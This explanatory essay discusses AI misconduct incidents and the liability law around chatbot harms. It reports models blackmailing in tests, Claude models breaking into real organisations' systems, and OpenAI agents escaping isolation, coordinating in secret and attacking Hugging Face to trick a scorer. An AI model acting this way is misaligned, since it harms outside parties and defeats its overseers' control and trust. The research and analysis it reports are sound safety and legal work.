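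Anthropic's researchers now think a gap in training was largely responsible for the blackmail. Almost all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. They suggest that in the blackmail test the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

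On this account, the blackmail happened because the web contained stories about scheming AI and because safety training did not keep the model from falling back on them. Either cause might have been harmless without the other. Anthropic's summary for general readers gives both, but the sentence on X mentions only the stories, for which other people were responsible.

The evidence against the other two hypotheses is uneven. When Kutasov and colleagues gave a small model further training with rewards, its behaviour improved, even in the version that had no special preparation, so those rewards evidently did not encourage blackmail. But all the training tasks were aimed at making the model harmless, so the experiment provides little evidence about side effects from training in coding or other skills. That possibility deserved more attention, because three months later Anthropic suspected that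 flawed training tasks had contributed to real break-ins.

### Changing the name, the examples and the stories

Some of the evidence for a gap comes from a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario called it something other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had taught it how "Claude" behaves more than how an AI should behave. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, and Kutasov and colleagues reported this comparison for sabotage, not for blackmail. The comparison also doesn't show where the model got its idea of other AIs. They say only that it "most likely" came from science fiction.

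They also tried to fill the gap. They had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. (These figures aren't comparable with the 96%, which is for a different model and for blackmail alone.)

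The team then generated better examples by instructing Claude to think carefully about ethics and rules while writing its responses, and deleted those instructions before training. The resulting responses explained *why* the AI resisted, and after training on them, Sonnet 4's rate fell to 3%. A larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. The team got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text by using examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice.

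These results show that Anthropic could correct the behaviour, but that the obvious correction hardly worked. Using the company's scoring model to select training examples didn't help much either. The results were worse than 15%, apparently because the model couldn't recognise good behaviour in these situations. In 2025 Anthropic could fairly have said that it didn't yet know how to fix the problem, though it was responsible for a scoring model that couldn't detect it.

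A company could also improve its test score without much improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on additional text before its chat training. Some of it was about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and the rest was stories about AIs behaving well. With a large collection of this text, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

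So what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves. But this doesn't prove that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because good examples might help no matter what the original cause was. A direct test would be to remove those stories and retrain the model from scratch, which would be extremely expensive for a model of Claude's size.

Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. That is encouraging, although the scenario has been public since 2025 and newer models may have read about it. (The experiments avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario.)

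Anthropic could have prevented this, because it knew that Claude would be using tools and that Claude's safety training barely covered tool use. Science fiction writers could hardly have done so. Anthropic might not have guessed that the result would be blackmail, and it deserves credit for finding the problem through its own tests and publishing it.

### Removing the text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the direct test on smaller models. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models had the same design and differed in what they read about AI during pretraining:

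- One read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- One read the same text after a filter had removed most mentions of AI and of sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data.
- One read the ordinary text plus computer-generated documents about AIs behaving badly, which made up about 1% of the total.
- One read the ordinary text plus a similar amount about AIs behaving well in difficult situations.

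The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or secretly to the AI's own values. Some questions were based on articles and others on textbooks, and the added documents covered only the situations in the article-based questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

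| What the model read about AI | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered text | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

The filtering result is the best evidence for Anthropic's statement on X, because ordinary text about AI made the model choose worse. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, favourable or not, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stories about evil machines. That discussion also includes technical research on how AI might deceive people, so some of the text came from people trying to make AI safer.

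Adding bad examples had a much smaller effect than adding good ones, and none on the textbook questions. With bad examples, the model went from choosing the bad option 45% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, to 51%, about the same as guessing. Good examples lowered the rate to 9%. Practice on similar situations may explain part of that fall, but the rate fell just as steeply on the textbook questions, for which the model had read no matching documents.

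All four models then went through identical post-training, but their pretraining still mattered. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. The difference might have been smaller with other post-training, because the safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not AIs that seek power.

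After post-training, the model trained on extra examples of bad AI behaviour behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit the simple story that reading about evil AI makes a model evil. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But bad examples added only late in pretraining could produce harm that lasted through post-training. The team lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

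The study supports Anthropic's claim that web text contributed to the problem, but it weakens that claim as an excuse, because a developer can add good examples and choose when to add them. Using them only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as using them throughout, with final rates of 15.2% and 13.2%. The models trained on good examples lost 2 to 4 percentage points on average in tests of general ability. Anthropic didn't have these results when it trained Claude 4, but developers have had them since February 2026. They should still be cautious about applying them to much larger models, or to agents that act instead of answering multiple-choice questions.

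### Anthropic's changing account of its break-ins

The blackmail tests had only fictional victims, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been taking security tests in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Although the prompts said they had no internet access, they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

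Anthropic's explanation changed over the next six weeks. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It said Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems it attacked were simulations. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and didn't use the misunderstanding to shift the blame to Irregular.

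By 31 August, Anthropic had added two faults in the models to its explanation. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it carry on, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It also discussed a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model had still taken unauthorised actions, so a misconfiguration couldn't be the whole explanation.

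In September Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed. It had based the claim on the reasoning the models wrote while they worked, much of which described the internet as a simulation. The company had since replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence to see what changed the models' behaviour.

The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which had published malicious software on a public site. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but didn't significantly change what it did. When told outright in a message that the target was real, the model always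 abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

Claude Opus 4.7 needed a different correction. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. Evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced how often the model kept engaging with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was read-only. An explicit prohibition from the operator stopped the engagement entirely.

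The false statement about internet access therefore contributed to the harm, but it doesn't explain everything the models did. Clearer instructions might not have been enough to prevent the harm. In July, Anthropic thought that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had said which systems were off limits. But in the later replays, a reminder of the limits immediately before Mythos 5's next step stopped the model 90% of the time, while a reminder three steps earlier stopped it only 40% of the time.

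Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in its training, but it disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks it couldn't legitimately complete and was rewarded for accepting failure. The other didn't get this training and scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic chose to release the second version because staff found it much more usable.

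The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake and thinks the omission probably made Mythos 5 less well behaved. In a later experiment, it trained another copy with more of those tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

The decision resembles OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o, when the company also chose a version that people liked despite a weak warning. Anthropic has some excuse, because the difference in test scores was no larger than it had seen between earlier training runs, and it had some evidence that the extra tasks made the model lazy. But the people whose systems Mythos 5 entered had no say in the decision.

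Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents, whichever models were used. But the model also made a difference. In a simulation designed to provoke similar behaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation may exaggerate all three rates, partly because models that concluded they were in a simulation were right.

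Calling Claude reckless helps describe what needs fixing, but it doesn't move responsibility from Anthropic to Claude. Anthropic trained the model, decided to test it without its usual security safeguards, and relied on a single barrier to contain it. Irregular shares responsibility for the open connection but not for how Anthropic trained Claude.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's case began earlier in July, when its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In its first statement, quoted by Cyber Daily, OpenAI said the models had been running with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation". They had exploited previously unknown security flaws to escape an environment meant to isolate them, whereas Claude had simply found an open internet connection. OpenAI's models had also used an improvised message board to work together.

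Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The test's instructions allowed only one method, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside the test's scope. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

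This can be explained without stories about evil AI, and neither company's account of its break-ins relies on them. Much of the explanation in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concerns training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, complicated forms of cheating became more common and the training then reinforced them. Agents also learned to communicate in unauthorised ways, which OpenAI thinks began as a side effect of training them to work in teams.

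An experiment at Anthropic offers some support. The company deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary Claude models did. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to this kind of attack, but it can't show how much cheating contributed to OpenAI's case, because Anthropic used its own model.

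The test itself made matters worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues likewise found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Giving up would have been the right response, but according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the main model was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work".

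OpenAI had also left off protections it uses in its products. When it later ran the test with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI's monitoring program would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody had turned it on for these tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company didn't discover the breach until a week after it happened.

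Developers need to know what a model can do before they release it. That is a reason to switch off some safeguards in such a test and let the model attempt an attack inside it, but not to stop monitoring what the model does.

OpenAI accurately described the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed", but it didn't use this to excuse itself. It said the incident should never have happened and listed its own failures. A developer might be tempted to use the same fact for a new version of the mirror defence, blaming the model itself instead of society or the user.

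OpenAI's handling of its agents was a small example of the problem of many hands. In late May, a team there noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents overloaded the system that hosted the board, and the security team rebuilt it, which deleted the board. The leaders handling the overload didn't know what the other team had seen. The tests resumed, and within days the agents had built another board. By then OpenAI had enough information to know that its agents could reach the internet without permission, though it may not have been able to predict an attack on Hugging Face.

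Outsiders can check only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read more than a thousand transcripts, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained the main model. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the public still depends on OpenAI to explain why its training led to that behaviour. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and to employees, who may share confidential information.

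## Lawsuits over deaths and the law of liability: misuse or defective design

When someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the family can sue the company that made it. American families usually argue that the chatbot had a design defect, meaning a fault in its design rather than a fault in one copy or a missing warning. Companies often answer with the misuse defence, arguing that the harm came from using the product in a forbidden or unforeseeable way. This is close to the request version of the mirror defence, but it succeeds in court only under certain conditions. The two best-known cases are *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which ended in a settlement, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still going on. No court has decided what caused the death in either case.

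### What the Garcia ruling decided

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after one of these chatbots urged him to come home to her. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology.

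The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway largely refused. A judge deciding such a request assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) therefore sets out Garcia's account without testing it. In that account, the characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted they were real people, and the app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that the app had no way to protect her son or alert an adult when he mentioned suicide.

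The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the claims and that the app wasn't a product. On the first point, Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports, but she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to *receive* speech. She therefore left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

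The law professor Eric Goldman thinks she got this badly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, he writes that words strung together are obviously speech, and that the real question is who the speaker is. He also notices that the defendants avoided that question by arguing from the listener's rights, which left them free to deny being the publisher in a later case. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own protected speech will find it hard to argue that it only passed on someone else's words.

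On the second point, Character Technologies had argued that software isn't a tangible good, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. Her examples of possible defects included the lack of age checks and the lack of a way to report problems. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

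Goldman calls the line between an app's defects and its expression illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. That seems too strong for some features, since a jury doesn't need to read any conversations to decide whether an app should have checked a child's age. But his objection works well against a claim that a chatbot was too flattering or too romantic, because that defect consists of what the chatbot wrote. He also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic sites, so the rule isn't as absolute as he thought.

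Conway also let Garcia's claims proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. Goldman fears that this could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build with its model. The ruling looks narrower than that, because Garcia had alleged that Google "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app, which is more than selling access to a model. Conway also thought it plausible that Google knew the app was defective, because in 2021 Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot after employees raised concerns. Goldman points out that Google might later have shown that those problems had been fixed.

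On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled, and the court dismissed and closed the case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026), a later ruling on lawyers' fees. In April the court gave them more time to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. A settlement isn't an admission of fault. Other families can still cite the 2025 ruling as an example, but it doesn't bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed its reasoning.

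### Two tests for a defective design

If *Garcia* had gone to trial, a jury would have had to decide whether the design was defective. American courts mostly use two tests, and California accepts either, under a 1978 case called *Barker v. Lull Engineering* about an overturned loading vehicle:

- **Consumer expectations.** A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
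- **Risks and benefits.** A design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost or made worse.

The first test suits products that people understand from everyday use. Most people would probably not expect a homework helper to discuss methods of suicide with a child. But they may have no clear idea of how well a chatbot should recognise a crisis after months of conversation, so the second test is more useful for that question.

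Suppose a family argues that a chatbot should stop ordinary conversation and offer a human helpline once a user has clearly stated a plan to die. The company could answer that this would interrupt novelists and worried friends, and might cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to. The jury would weigh those drawbacks against the deaths that the change could prevent. It would then decide whether the company should have sold the chatbot as designed, without having to identify a perfect design.

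California also has an unusual rule that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In many other states, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The California rule helps families who can't see how a company trained its model or what its tests found, because the company has those records and loses if it can't justify its choices.

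These tests belong to strict liability, in which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. It generally covers products but not services, so a family suing over a service usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. This is why companies work so hard to argue that a chatbot isn't a product, although winning that argument wouldn't end most of the suits.

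### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Carrier Management, they allege that ChatGPT gave him practical help with the method and offered to help him write a suicide note.

The family also blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he was using. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, they accuse OpenAI of releasing it despite concerns about flattery and safety. In a memorandum covering *Raine* and seven more cases, lawyers for other families allege similar faults: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, and a tendency to keep conversations going. The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew can't have contributed to this death,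 because it was released about two weeks afterwards, so the family's case has to be about the earlier version.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it. Its main points were these:

1. Raine had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.
2. ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and people he trusted more than 100 times.
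3. He had misused ChatGPT, broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safeguards.
4. Section 230, the US law on content supplied by other people, barred the claims.

OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, saying the family had quoted only selected parts. The complaint is fair if true, since a few messages can misrepresent months of conversation. But outsiders can't check either side's account while the transcripts stay sealed.

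The first point concerns causation, because it is harder to show that ChatGPT caused Raine's death if he was already at high risk. But under California law a defect has to be a substantial factor in a death, not the only cause, and it can be a substantial factor even if the person was already ill. OpenAI also said in its filing that Raine had described asking people for help and being ignored. That could mean that other people failed him, or that he relied more heavily on the chatbot as a result, which OpenAI would have had reason to expect of some users.

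Both sides can use the 100 referrals. They are evidence that the safeguards did something, and a jury might think OpenAI had done what it reasonably could if its product repeatedly told a boy to seek help. They also suggest that the product detected the danger many times and continued the conversation. The family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the software could detect a crisis, and the main problem was that nothing more happened when it did.

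After the suit, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and get an alert if a teenager may be in distress. Improving a product isn't an admission that the old one was defective, and companies would be slower to improve products if courts treated it as one. But California lets juries in strict liability cases hear about later improvements, and these controls are some evidence that a safer design was feasible.

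### Misuse that a company can foresee

OpenAI's third point is the misuse defence. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The two sides disagree partly about facts. OpenAI says Raine disguised his intentions to get past warnings. The family allege that ChatGPT itself suggested he could get the information by saying it was for a story. If they can prove that, the workaround looks much less like misuse.

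Even deliberate misuse doesn't automatically excuse a company. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. Cars are the usual example. Manufacturers don't intend their cars to crash, and many crashes happen because drivers speed or drink, but crashes are foreseeable, so manufacturers have to design cars to protect the people inside. The duty falls on manufacturers because they can change every car before selling it, while a warning not to crash would have little effect.

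OpenAI's terms of use forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require people under 18 to have a parent's permission. These rules may persuade a jury that a user shares the blame. But a ban is poor evidence that a use was unforeseeable, because a company that bans a use has evidently thought of it.

There is better evidence than the terms of what OpenAI knew. In 2023 Henderson and colleagues described tests by OpenAI's safety team in which early versions of GPT-4 readily answered a question about hiding self-harm from other people. They also cited a news report from that year about a man who had ended his life after a chatbot encouraged him. In August 2025, the month the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It matters a great deal when OpenAI first knew this, and the court records may eventually show it.

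OpenAI has better legal arguments than misuse. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide, often regarding it as a separate act that broke the chain of causes. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who weren't professional therapists had no legal duty to prevent the suicide of a man they had counselled. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot is even less like a therapist. The families would answer that the counsellors hadn't designed a product for hundreds of millions of people, and that the chatbot allegedly gave practical help with the suicide as well as failing to prevent it.

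### How a jury divides the blame

Misuse that doesn't excuse a company can still reduce what it pays. Under comparative fault, a jury sets the total damages and assigns each party a percentage of the fault. California has applied this rule to strict product liability since 1978.

Suppose a chatbot gives a man dangerous advice, and he follows it after dismissing two clear warnings. (The case is invented.) The jury finds that the design was defective and puts the damages at $10 million. It assigns 30% of the fault to him for ignoring the warnings and 70% to the company. The company pays

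$10 million × (1 − 0.30) = $7 million

and he bears the other $3 million of the loss himself. If he has died, his family's award falls in the same way.

If the company had proved that his misuse was unforeseeable and the sole cause, it would have paid nothing. The mirror defence usually treats blame as all or nothing, too. Comparative fault lets a jury find the user at fault without clearing the company.

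But the result depends on the state. If the jury had assigned 60% of the fault to the user, the company would have paid $4 million in California but nothing in Florida, where a 2023 law generally bars people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries from recovering damages. In such a state, a company has a strong reason to argue about the user's share of the fault even when it can't avoid blame entirely.

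Now suppose the chatbot came from a small deployer that used another company's model, and the jury splits the 70% into 50% ($5 million) for the deployer and 20% ($2 million) for the developer. In California, companies in the same product's supply chain can each be liable to the plaintiff for the full $7 million, and then have to divide it between themselves. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because the injured person doesn't have to work out which company made which mistake before being paid.

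Jurors set the percentages of fault by judging how badly each party behaved and how much each contributed to the harm, so two juries could reasonably reach different numbers. Jurors compare a child's conduct with that of a careful child of the same age, so they would usually assign a 14-year-old a smaller share of the fault than an adult who did the same thing.

### Who created the words?

Section 230 could end a case before it reaches a jury. Congress passed it in 1996, mainly with websites that publish their users' posts in mind. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another person or company provided. But anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information counts as its provider, so a service has no protection for information it helped to create.

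A well-known housing case shows when Section 230 protects a website. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. It also gave them an empty box for comments. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect the site for the required questions, because the site had contributed materially to the alleged illegality. Section 230 did protect it for the comments, which users had written without being told what to say.

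A chatbot's reply is hard to treat like a comment posted by a user, because the product generates the answer, even though the user supplies the question and perhaps some facts. Under the data version of the mirror defence, the reply originates with the people who wrote the training text. That argument is weak when the reply contains something nobody had written, such as ChatGPT's false claim about Mark Lemley.

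Henderson and colleagues argue that liability depends on technical details, and they consider several designs separately, including untuned models, systems that only quote, and systems that search for sources. A company whose product shows an exact quotation from a web page, with a link, can argue fairly convincingly that somebody else provided the information. That argument is weaker if a model rewrites the page, and weaker still if it adds an accusation that the page doesn't contain. Henderson and colleagues don't favour blanket immunity, but they also warn against broad liability, and they want the law to reward specific measures that make models safer. If immunity depends on design, companies might choose the design that protects them best in court. Quoting a dangerous web page word for word, for example, isn't necessarily safer than summarising it with a warning.

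Families can also try to get around Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its words. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, parents sued Snapchat's maker after their sons died in a high-speed car crash, arguing that a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the claim proceed because the claim treated Snap as a product designer, not a publisher. The families' claims about ChatGPT's memory and missing alerts are similar. A claim that ChatGPT offered to write a suicide note is more directly about content, so the families need to show that OpenAI helped create that content.

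American courts don't have to follow Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which treated autocomplete suggestions as Google's own content. A 2023 US Senate bill would have stated that Section 230 doesn't cover generative AI, but Congress didn't pass it.

### The suits of 2026

*Raine* is now part of a much larger proceeding. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, was a step toward handling 12 cases from four counties together in San Francisco. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and another plaintiff opposed it. Some of the 12 cases concern deaths, and others concern psychological harm to people who are still alive. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December there were 33 cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman.

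Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and decide common legal questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. The order did not decide whether the design was defective or who was to blame. Even if the families prove a common defect, each will still have to show what it did to their own relative.

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, made dark statements that kept him engaged, and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), he says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count alone is weak evidence, because Mathias was interested in Stoicism and both words are common in that subject. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT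 neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. If that is true, it happened months after OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers, so the company would find it harder to argue that it hadn't foreseen the danger.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states share lawyers and use long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June.

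A state that sues over false safety claims has to show that OpenAI told the public something untrue or misleading, but doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Blaming the user's behaviour or the training data is a weak defence, because only OpenAI decided what to promise. The suits cite examples of ChatGPT encouraging suicide or delusions as evidence that the promises were false. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

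The request version is much stronger in the suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in one suit OpenAI also argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

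The gunman chose to kill people, and if ChatGPT gave him only facts he could have found in a library, it is hard to see what a better design would have changed. Encouragement would be different, because he couldn't have found that in a library. A lot therefore depends on transcripts that the court hasn't yet weighed.

OpenAI's argument about knowledge is also stronger against the claim that it should have warned the police about one man than against the claim that it designed its model unsafely. It would have needed some reason to suspect the man before warning the police, but to design a model that handles talk of violence safely, it only had to foresee that somebody would ask. It had foreseen this by 2023, when its testers asked early versions of GPT-4 how to kill as many people as possible for a dollar, and the model answered.

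California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in involves no harmful request by a user. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI's admission that the incident should never have happened doesn't mean that the company broke the law.

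Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had filed a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that the companies were investigating thousands of cases in which models had acted without human intervention. One example is an AI agent that allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order, not damages, so a judge wouldn't have to divide a payment among the people and companies involved.

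### California rules out blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. This covers a shop that deploys a model as well as the model's developer.

AB 316 doesn't itself make anyone liable, and it expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of others. If Hugging Face itself sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI couldn't argue that its agents had acted on their own. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect this kind of attack, or that Hugging Face's security was poor. It's less clear how the law applies to the state's suit, because AB 316 refers to harm to the plaintiff and the agents didn't attack California's own computers.

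AB 316 probably makes little difference in *Raine*. OpenAI has argued there that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, not that ChatGPT acted on its own, and the law still allows the misuse argument. It bars the version of the mirror defence that blames the model, and mostly leaves juries to judge the versions that blame the user or society.

### Europe decides that software is a product

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, software counts as a product, including AI systems. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to succeed in a European court by arguing that software isn't a tangible good. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into their national laws. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity.

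A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include foreseeable misuse, for instance by children, according to the directive's introductory text. They must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under such a rule, Microsoft couldn't have escaped liability for Tay just by saying that it was harmless at launch. A company can also be liable for a defect that arises later through a software update under its control.

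Several other rules bear on arguments that companies have made in the American cases:

- A company can't exclude or limit its liability to an injured person through its terms of use.
- A court can reduce the damages if the injured person was partly at fault, as in the $10 million example, but not because some third party also contributed.
- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses.
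- If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal role once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

The last two matter most for AI models, because the company holds most of the evidence. The company can still rebut the presumption, and a claimant won't get one by showing only that a death followed a conversation. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover defamation or discrimination as such, so it would do little to help the job applicant who got a less favourable reference letter because she was a woman.

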